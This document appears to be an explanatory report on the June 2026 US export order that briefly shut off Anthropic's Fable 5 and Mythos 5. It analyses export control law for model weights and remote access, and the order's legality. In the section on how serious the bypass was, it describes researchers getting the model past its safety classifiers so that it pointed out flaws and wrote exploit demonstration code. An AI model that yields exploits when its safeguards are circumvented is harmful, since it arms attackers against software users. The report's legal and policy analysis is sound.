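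Fourth, small countries can pool their money. The EU plans four or five shared "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI processors each. Pooling makes it affordable to run models domestically, but it doesn't close the gap in training, since one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 processors. Fifth, countries need people who can test, adapt and operate models, and reasons for those people to stay, because the hardware is of little use without them.

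The last measure is basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a pound spent on the baseline security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models, and they agree with the Stimson Center on this. Basic security is the only one of the six measures that needs no foreign model, chip or promise, and it is useful whether or not access stops again.

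### America's lead and its allies

The American argument for denying foreigners access is based on concern about China. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that US officials suspected Chinese entities could gain access to advanced American models and use them to attack critical infrastructure. On this view, every foreign customer is another possible route for theft or distillation, and a lead of a few months in hacking ability is worth annoying some allies. A ban on all foreigners also means officials don't have to tell honest customers from front companies.

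But shutting out an ally lengthens the lead over China only if China would otherwise have got the model through that ally. It doesn't slow Chinese developers' own progress. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had warned in April that people would get around any single point of control, and recommended several layers of control instead. These are good arguments against relying on a ban for long, but they are less persuasive against a ban of a few months. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a control that fails slowly still harms those it locks out in the meantime.

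Allies also contribute to American security. They run much of the same software, so a flaw that a German bank finds in a common product gets fixed for American banks too. The British institute has produced much of the best public evidence on what American models can do. Washington would lose some of this help if it kept allied defenders and testers out for long. Nobody has measured how much help it lost during the June shutdown, which was short and may have done little harm.

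The other danger for the United States is that customers leave. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute predicted that the threat of a cutoff would be "a big advantage to open models", many of which are Chinese. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said that businesses can't rely on something that could be switched off. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asserts that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. But customers who look elsewhere may not switch, and those who do may have other reasons, such as the low price of Chinese models.

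Some of the moves that people attribute to the order began before it. The Commission proposed its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, and Canada's national AI strategy, which promises more choice of AI tools, also came out before the shutdown. The French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a security model with European banks in May, when the obstacle was Anthropic's choice of who got access rather than an American ban. Legion's lawsuit and the EU's decision to plan for withdrawn access clearly did follow the order. Contrary to the prediction of an exodus, the Commission kept negotiating for Mythos all summer and accepted access when Anthropic agreed to provide it. Buyers can keep paying for American models while holding a downloaded Chinese one in reserve, so sales figures may be slow to show how much the order damaged trust.

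## Does export control law cover AI models and remote access to them?

The June shutdown showed that the US government can cut foreign customers off from an American model. Whether export control law allows this depends on what leaves the country, or reaches a foreigner, when someone uses the model. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company usually breaks the licensing rules if it exports an item that needs a licence without having one or qualifying for an exception.

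Sending model weights to a foreign laboratory is clearly an export. Having the model answer a query from a customer in Toronto probably isn't an export of the model, at least under the view the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held for years before June. But the answer might contain something the rules control.

### How the regulations work

Under the EAR, an item is a commodity, software or technology. BIS defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repair. For example, a lathe is a commodity, the program that controls it is software, and the drawings for building another lathe are technology. Model weights don't fit neatly into any of these categories, and their classification affects the people who work on them.

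The rules cover far more items than they restrict. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, covers every item in the United States and every item of American origin abroad, with some exclusions. A company needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one for that item, destination, user or use. Many of those requirements come from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item without an entry can usually be exported without a licence, but Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that it remains subject to controls on particular users and uses.

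The simplest kind of export is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person inside the country is a deemed export, which counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of a protected group such as refugees. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

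A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them in speech or writing. Walking past a locked server is not a release, because it reveals none of the technology inside.

| What happens | Is there an item? | Has someone exported it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to a laboratory abroad | Yes | Yes |
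| A foreign employee handles weights in California | Yes | Probably, if weights are technology and not object code |
| A customer abroad prompts a model on a US server | Yes, the model | Probably not, since the model stays on the server |
| The customer's answer contains exploit code | It depends on the exploit | Yes, if the answer is an item, because it leaves the country |

### Weights sent abroad and weights seen at home

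A developer exports model weights whether it posts them abroad on a disk, lets a foreign partner download them, or copies them to a data centre in Ireland to give European customers faster answers.

Sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it from end to end to an approved standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. This exclusion protects backups and transfers. It is less likely to protect a company that decrypts the weights abroad to run the model, especially if foreign staff or a foreign cloud firm can then read them.

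Export controls may also apply when a foreign employee in California has access to a model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers access to weights probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. He also warns that a strict control could lock out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the safeguards that worry the government.

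But this assumes that weights are technology. Weights resemble object code in some ways, because a computer uses them to run the model and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. If a court classed them as object code, showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would not be a deemed export, but sending them abroad would still be an export of software.

In 2025 BIS treated model weights as technology by listing them under ECCN 4E091, where the E marks technology (D marks software). It is harder to say whether a whole model is technology. The EAR's definition lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that word back to at least 1996, when it can't have referred to anything like Fable 5.

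### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to send certain model weights anywhere in the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the requirement covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A related provision extended it to weights produced abroad with certain advanced chips under US control, including weights modified by later training.

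Sources differ on what happened to the rule. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it as soon as he retook office, the Harvard Law Review says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Mayer Brown's description was the accurate one when it was written, in June 2026.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. But an agency normally has to publish a formal notice to remove a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reported at the time that BIS had only "initiated" the rescission and promised to publish a notice later.

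The notice took 18 months. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations in April 2026. On 31 May, BIS said again, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that it was not enforcing the rule's new requirements. BIS formally ended the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 through a new rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it states that it never enforced the earlier rule.

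When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June, a licence requirement for weights still formally existed. It would have done little to restrict Fable's customers, who never received any weights. That requirement has since been removed. Weights still count as an item, and sending them abroad still counts as an export, but a developer needs a licence only because of the destination, the user or the use, or because BIS has sent it an "is informed" letter. BIS could also put weights or models in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items awaiting a permanent classification.

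### A customer who only sends prompts

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a server in the United States, to check a contract. She gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The government can require a licence for her access only if something in this exchange counts as exporting the model.

In an earlier advisory opinion on similar questions, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality, whereas the June order required Anthropic to do nearly the opposite.

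In its next opinion, listed in *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 2011), BIS considered whether a cloud company makes a deemed export when its foreign IT administrators can see technology that customers have stored. BIS thought it did not, because the company was not the exporter of that data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS used the same reasoning in the earlier opinion, treating the provider as selling a service while customers put data in and took it out. The 2011 opinion wouldn't help Anthropic's own foreign researchers, because the weights they handle belong to Anthropic.

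The closest match is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), in which customers used all the features of a program on an American server without downloading it, much as people use Fable, rather than just renting computing power. BIS found "no export of software". It took the same view where the customer was a foreign government and the program was an encryption product for which a download might have required a licence. DeButts (2014) concluded that companies could lawfully serve customers abroad in this way without export authorisation. Mayer Brown says that industry has relied widely on the three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

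Commerce has some room to distinguish these opinions. In the 2014 opinion, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain what it meant. BIS also warned that a change in the facts could change the legal result. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 could not see what its customers were running, while Anthropic supplies the model that composes the answer. The reasoning has also drawn criticism. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the 2009 logic "a bit at odds" with the usual approach to exports and saw "no clear victor" in BIS's second attempt.

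These points matter mainly for the content of an answer. If the answer the lawyer receives contains technology, the provider may have exported that technology, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has exported the model.

Commerce could instead argue that access to a model is itself a release of the model. Harvard Law Review finds this a considerable stretch. When BIS (2016) rewrote the definitions of export and release, it said it was clarifying how the controls apply to technology and software sent and stored electronically, including through cloud computing. So it had remote services in mind, but it still defined a release as something that reveals technology or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS also said then that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release.

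Commerce could answer that a customer can obtain the technology without seeing the weights by distilling the model, which means training a rival model on its answers. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this risk, because it has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

Harvard Law Review replies by comparing a model to object code. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, slowly and imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a prompt count as a release.

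The comparison works well for a foreign engineer in California but less well for the lawyer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to transfers inside the United States. A company that sends object code to Canada is exporting software in the ordinary way. The lawyer's better argument is that she receives no code. Distillation also takes a great many answers. Ten questions about a contract reveal almost nothing about how to build Fable 5, though ten million well-chosen ones might reveal a lot. The risk of distillation is therefore a reason to limit or monitor bulk use, but a poor one for treating every prompt as a release.

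A newer provision might suit Commerce better, though Commerce would have to read it broadly too. Since December 2024, the EAR have given a software key, which lets a customer use a program, the same classification as the program. If an exporter needs a licence for the program, it needs one for the key. Commerce could say that the login or API key a customer uses to reach a model is a software key. But the provision is written for exporters that send the customer both a program and its key. BIS also kept its 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts in place when it adopted the provision. If logins counted as software keys, a company would need a licence to let a foreign subscriber use controlled software online, a result BIS rejected in that opinion.

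### Reaching a service in other ways

BIS can restrict some services without calling them exports. It pointed out in the 2009 opinion that an American company needs a licence for a service it knows will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. These rules now also cover some military-intelligence uses. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to investigate. The rules wouldn't support a ban on serving Canadian law firms, but Commerce could probably use them to stop a developer from serving a customer that the developer had good reason to believe was a Chinese intelligence unit, even if the developer transferred no model weights.

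The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes. But Treasury imposes them under a different statute, which covers various transactions and property dealings as well as exports. The sanctions are therefore weak evidence of what Commerce may do under the Export Control Reform Act.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. According to Rozenshtein, the bill would extend Commerce's export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown reported that it was still pending on 30 June.

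Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't reach remote access. The inference is reasonable but not decisive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and what one chamber thought in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a 2018 statute. The bill is stronger evidence when read with the opinions of 2009 to 2014, because BIS and the House seem to have read the law the same way.

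The bill would allow Commerce to regulate remote use of an item, but it would not by itself require a licence for a model like Fable 5. Officials would still have to decide which models, customers and uses need one.

The chip rule of November 2026 shows how much Commerce can do without the bill. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. A Chinese company that can't import the chips could otherwise train its models in a data centre in Malaysia.

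The rule controls the chips, so it doesn't have to treat that remote use as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means above 12 million units on BIS's scale of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

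The condition still applies after the chips arrive. A data centre that later exceeds the threshold by taking on such customers needs a licence for the change of use. Operators can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work among sites that function as a single whole. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the rule may still end up in court.

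Commerce could use the same technique for weights. If a developer wanted to copy a model to a data centre abroad, BIS could make the licence depend on whom that centre serves. The technique doesn't work for a model that stays on a server in Virginia, because there is no export to attach the condition to.

European law defines exports somewhat more broadly. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, a company exports software or technology when it makes them available electronically to someone outside the EU. Offering weights for download clearly counts. Letting a foreign customer use a model on a European server is less clearly an export, because the customer again receives only answers. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so a Brazilian engineer could usually work on controlled technology in Paris without an export licence.

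### An answer that contains an exploit

If a customer abroad gets past the safeguards and the model writes her a working exploit, the answer leaves the United States when the provider transmits it to her computer. It remains uncertain whether that answer is an item that needs a licence.

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer could itself be technology under the EAR. Technology includes information necessary for developing or using items that the EAR cover, and those items include some equipment and software for attacking computers. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore qualify. This reading avoids the question of whether prompting a model releases it, because the customer receives the answer.

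Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter, which cited provisions on military-intelligence uses and emerging technology, required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. An answer that nobody has requested doesn't exist yet, so a ban on all access restricts potential technology, which BIS has said is not a release. These are good objections to using Rozenshtein's theory to defend the June letter, but they have less force against a future rule that names the kinds of answers it covers. Rozenshtein himself thinks that a blanket ban would also depend on the premise that the developer's safeguards can't stop the model from giving dangerous answers.

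It is also unclear who would be the exporter. In 2009 BIS decided that when a customer takes away data produced on rented computers, the provider generally isn't the exporter of that data. If this applied to a model's answers, Anthropic would not be exporting the exploit. But those customers supplied their own programs and data, so a provider whose model wrote the exploit has a weaker argument that it isn't the exporter.

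Some exploits are what export officials call intrusion software. BIS defines this as software built or altered to hide from monitoring tools or to get past a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract data, change data, or make a program carry out outside instructions. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as the sandbox in which a browser isolates a web page. An exploit that breaks out of the sandbox and takes over the computer fits the definition well. The WordPress attack of July 2026 is a doubtful case because it worked by confusing the site's permission checks.

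The control list restricts the technology for developing intrusion software and software specially designed to generate, command or deliver it, but not intrusion software itself. Detailed instructions for building an exploit might therefore need a licence even though the exploit on its own may not.

### What happened when governments tried this before

Those entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists and write them into their own laws. The group added intrusion software in 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The EU adopted the entries, and in May 2015 BIS proposed an American version.

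Security researchers objected strongly, chiefly on the grounds that technology for developing an exploit is often the same information a defender needs to understand a flaw. A researcher who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed a licence to explain it to the company. An American firm might have needed one to discuss the flaw with a foreign member of its own security team, because that would have been a deemed export. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Companies that sell tools for testing their customers' defences feared that the rule would cover those tools too.

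BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States renegotiated with its partners. In 2017 the group agreed on exemptions for responding to cyber incidents and for vulnerability disclosure, which covers sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. BIS issued its own rule only in 2021, which added a licence exception that allows many exports of security tools but keeps limits on sales to some governments and countries.

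This history is a fairly strong warning about controls on model output. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the July break-in, their requests included real attack commands. The exemptions would probably free an answer to such a request from the control on technology, because the staff were responding to an incident. But a provider would have to know that, because the exemptions depend on why people are exchanging the information. The text of a request can't prove the reason, as developers have found with their classifiers.

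The entry for tools that generate intrusion software might conceivably cover a model itself, since a cyber-capable model generates exploits. The difficulty is the term "specially designed", which BIS illustrates with a garage door opener. Someone could use one to send a signal to an explosive charge, but it isn't specially designed for that because it lacks the range and secure signal usually required. A device that had both would meet the first part of the definition.

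A model good enough to break into a hardened browser might qualify by that test. But the definition excludes software that its makers developed for general purposes, if documents from the time of development prove it. Anthropic would have a good case for this exclusion, because by its account Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning. OpenAI would have a weaker case for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained specially for security work. The control would therefore apply more easily to the specialised model than to the general one, even though the general one did better on some of OpenAI's own tests of hacking skill.

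Even if the entry covered a model, it would control the model as software, and under BIS's 2014 reasoning, a customer who uses software on a server doesn't receive an export of it. The intrusion-software rules might therefore require a licence for sending some weights abroad, and might cover some of a model's answers, but they are a weak basis for banning prompting.

### Published information and code as speech

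The EAR don't cover published information and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website is enough. Weights that anyone may download and pass on are therefore outside the EAR, and the 2025 rule on weights applied only to closed models. A model's answer that only repeats a published account of a known flaw should also be outside the EAR, so a control on answers would mostly affect exploits for flaws that aren't yet public.

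According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception for Fable 5. The argument is weaker because Anthropic has never published the weights, but it is stronger if one accepts the government's theory that access is an export because every answer releases the model's technology. Under that theory, Anthropic was releasing the technology to anyone who bought a subscription, and the EAR list subscriptions open to any buyer as one form of publication.

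Commerce could reasonably reply that developers' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. That restricts what customers do with the information, though perhaps not quite its "further dissemination". The exception would also not cover Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered it only to approved users.

BIS has narrowed the exception before, so that it does not cover some electronic files for making guns or some published encryption software. The encryption rules date from a long dispute in the 1990s, when the United States first treated strong encryption as a munition and then moved most of it to the Commerce Department's list. Oddly, the rules still exempt a printed book of encryption source code from the EAR but cover the same code on a disk unless its publisher meets further conditions.

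Two people who had written such code sued the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the larger panel never decided. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the revised rules were valid, and it accepted that the government may consider what code does when a computer runs it.

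These cases give developers limited protection. The Bernstein ruling is not binding. The Junger ruling concerns source code, which people write and read, whereas training produces weights that make no sense to a reader. Someone who publishes weights so that other researchers can study them has a stronger claim to be communicating than a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to them.

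The encryption rules also explicitly control internet distribution. BIS defined the "export" of encryption software to include making it available for transfer to people outside the United States, unless the person posting it takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. BIS has written no such definition for AI models. Even the encryption definition concerns people who obtain a copy of the program, and customers of Fable 5 never obtain a copy of the model.

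A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do. The First Amendment ordinarily covers a plain-English explanation of a software flaw, even if it would help a hacker. But courts would have to decide whose speech the explanation is, since neither Anthropic nor the customer wrote it. An American customer could avoid that problem by relying on her own right to receive information. A foreign customer in Toronto probably couldn't, because foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights.

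## What did the US order of June 2026 do, and was it lawful?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order stayed in force for 18 days, and by early December no court had publicly ruled on whether it was lawful.

Commerce cited two legal grounds and has a respectable argument for each. But one ground seems to require a public process, and nobody has shown that one took place. The other concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere.

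### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Officials had some reason to take the report seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

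Administration officials say they spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

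The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

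The order applied to foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. If Anthropic had blocked connections from abroad, foreign students and engineers in the United States would still have had access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, but those organisations also employ foreigners.

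A licence application was unlikely to help quickly. Under the regulation that Commerce cited, officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

Anthropic could perhaps have read the letter more narrowly. The sentence Bloomberg quoted covers exports of the models and doesn't mention prompts, and BIS had long held that using software on someone else's server is not an export of the software. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers and withheld only the weights from foreigners. But by its own account, officials had already demanded that it take the models down, and it would have risked prosecution by relying on the narrower reading.

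The shutdown also hurt users the government had no reason to suspect. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees". Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

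Commerce therefore let the less guarded model back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model's full abilities, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July, but it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

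### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the White House's lead on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

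Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the problem, Tom's Hardware reported. On 14 June an unnamed senior official blamed the control on the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said it had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the order, and that the flaws it saw were minor and already known.

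Anthropic later ran comparison tests. Three less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and it hasn't said how many attempts the other models needed or how much prompting they got. The tests also cover only what the researchers extracted. A more persistent attacker might have extracted more with the same technique, and Fable 5's underlying model was better at building exploits than any of the eight other models, so officials could reasonably have been worried.

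Anthropic answers that the technique only bypassed blocks in the safety margin, which covers probably harmless requests that Fable blocks as a precaution. This is convincing for the flaws that Fable pointed out, but less so for the exploit code, since the classifiers are meant to block exploit writing, among other things. Anthropic mentioned that code in its account of 30 June but not in its first statement.

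Anthropic has some outside support. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

Government testers at CAISI tried both the original safeguards and the improved ones, which block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so its agreement would be awkward for the government. But the judgement comes from Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

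Both sides agree that the bypass worked and that Anthropic kept the model online until the letter came. Their accounts of the refusal may both be partly true. Anthropic seems to have been unwilling to withdraw the model over a finding that it thought trivial and that officials had only described to it. It then had a fix within about two weeks, so a short deadline for one might have achieved the same result without a shutdown.

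So far, Anthropic has the better case on the finding. It has named the models it tested and described the results, while officials have published no technical evidence to support the term "cyber weapon".

### The emerging-technology ground

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists section 4817(b)(1) of *Title 50* of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, among the provisions that Lutnick cited. Under section 4817, the President and several agencies first identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Secretary then controls their export.

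Commerce's best argument is that Congress expected letters like this one. The section allows interim controls and gives the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export". A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws is also an obvious candidate for a technology essential to national security. And an interim control would be little use if officials had to spend months collecting public comments first.

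The problem is the first step, identification. The Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include a period for public notice and comment. Officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether controls slow its spread abroad. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the letter arrived. Nobody has pointed to a public process that identified it, or cyber-capable models in general, as an emerging technology. The words about interim controls may let Commerce skip writing a regulation, but they don't clearly let it skip the identification.

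Commerce could reply that the government had already identified a broader category. The nearest candidate is the 2025 rule on model weights, but relying on it would be strange because Commerce was refusing to enforce it.

Within a week, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned Commerce about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it. They also asked whether officials had judged every comparable model by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day the partial permission came.

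Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to control anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from the President's emergency economic powers. This limit may matter more than commentators have noticed. Commerce chose to rely on section 4817, which explicitly includes the protection, although Harvard Law Review treats the export regulations as lacking it and may be right about the regulations in general. One litigant has already argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which is more plausible for the written answers than for the model itself.

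### The military-intelligence ground

The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as a few countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

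Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick stated the risk, as the regulation requires, but gave no facts to support it.

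Commerce's best argument for applying this provision even to a law firm in Toronto, absurd as that may seem, is that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. The GRU might open an account through a front company in a friendly country or a recruit at an American university. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a Canadian customer from a Russian officer, so every foreign account was a possible route for diversion. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used ordinary commercial accounts to run Anthropic's coding agent in 2025, so the danger was real.

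The provision is the stronger of the two grounds. It also applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce didn't need an entry for these models on its control list, and judges usually defer to the government about how much risk to national security is acceptable.

It still has serious weaknesses. A requirement that covers every export of two products to every foreigner is hard to describe as one for "specific exports". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, but that those letters concern particular trading partners in China.

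The diversion argument would also apply to almost any product sold online, since spies could get it through a front company. If that possibility justified a worldwide licence requirement, the regulation's list of countries would no longer limit anything. The order also did not cover American customers, so spies could still have used an American front company.

The Amazon report also doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's hacking safeguards for its vetted users, so a way around Fable's safeguards added nothing to what those users could do. Commerce might have feared a leak from one of the partners, given the single-source report that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. But Sacks gave a different reason in public.

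Both grounds cover ordinary customers only if remote access counts as an export, which is doubtful. A court might have upheld the order as it applied to the weights, including foreign employees' access to them, and rejected the rest. But the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees was among the first that Commerce dropped.

### Was the order retaliation?

Some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk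 and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in its favour. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process before punishing it. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

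However, a divided panel of another court, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

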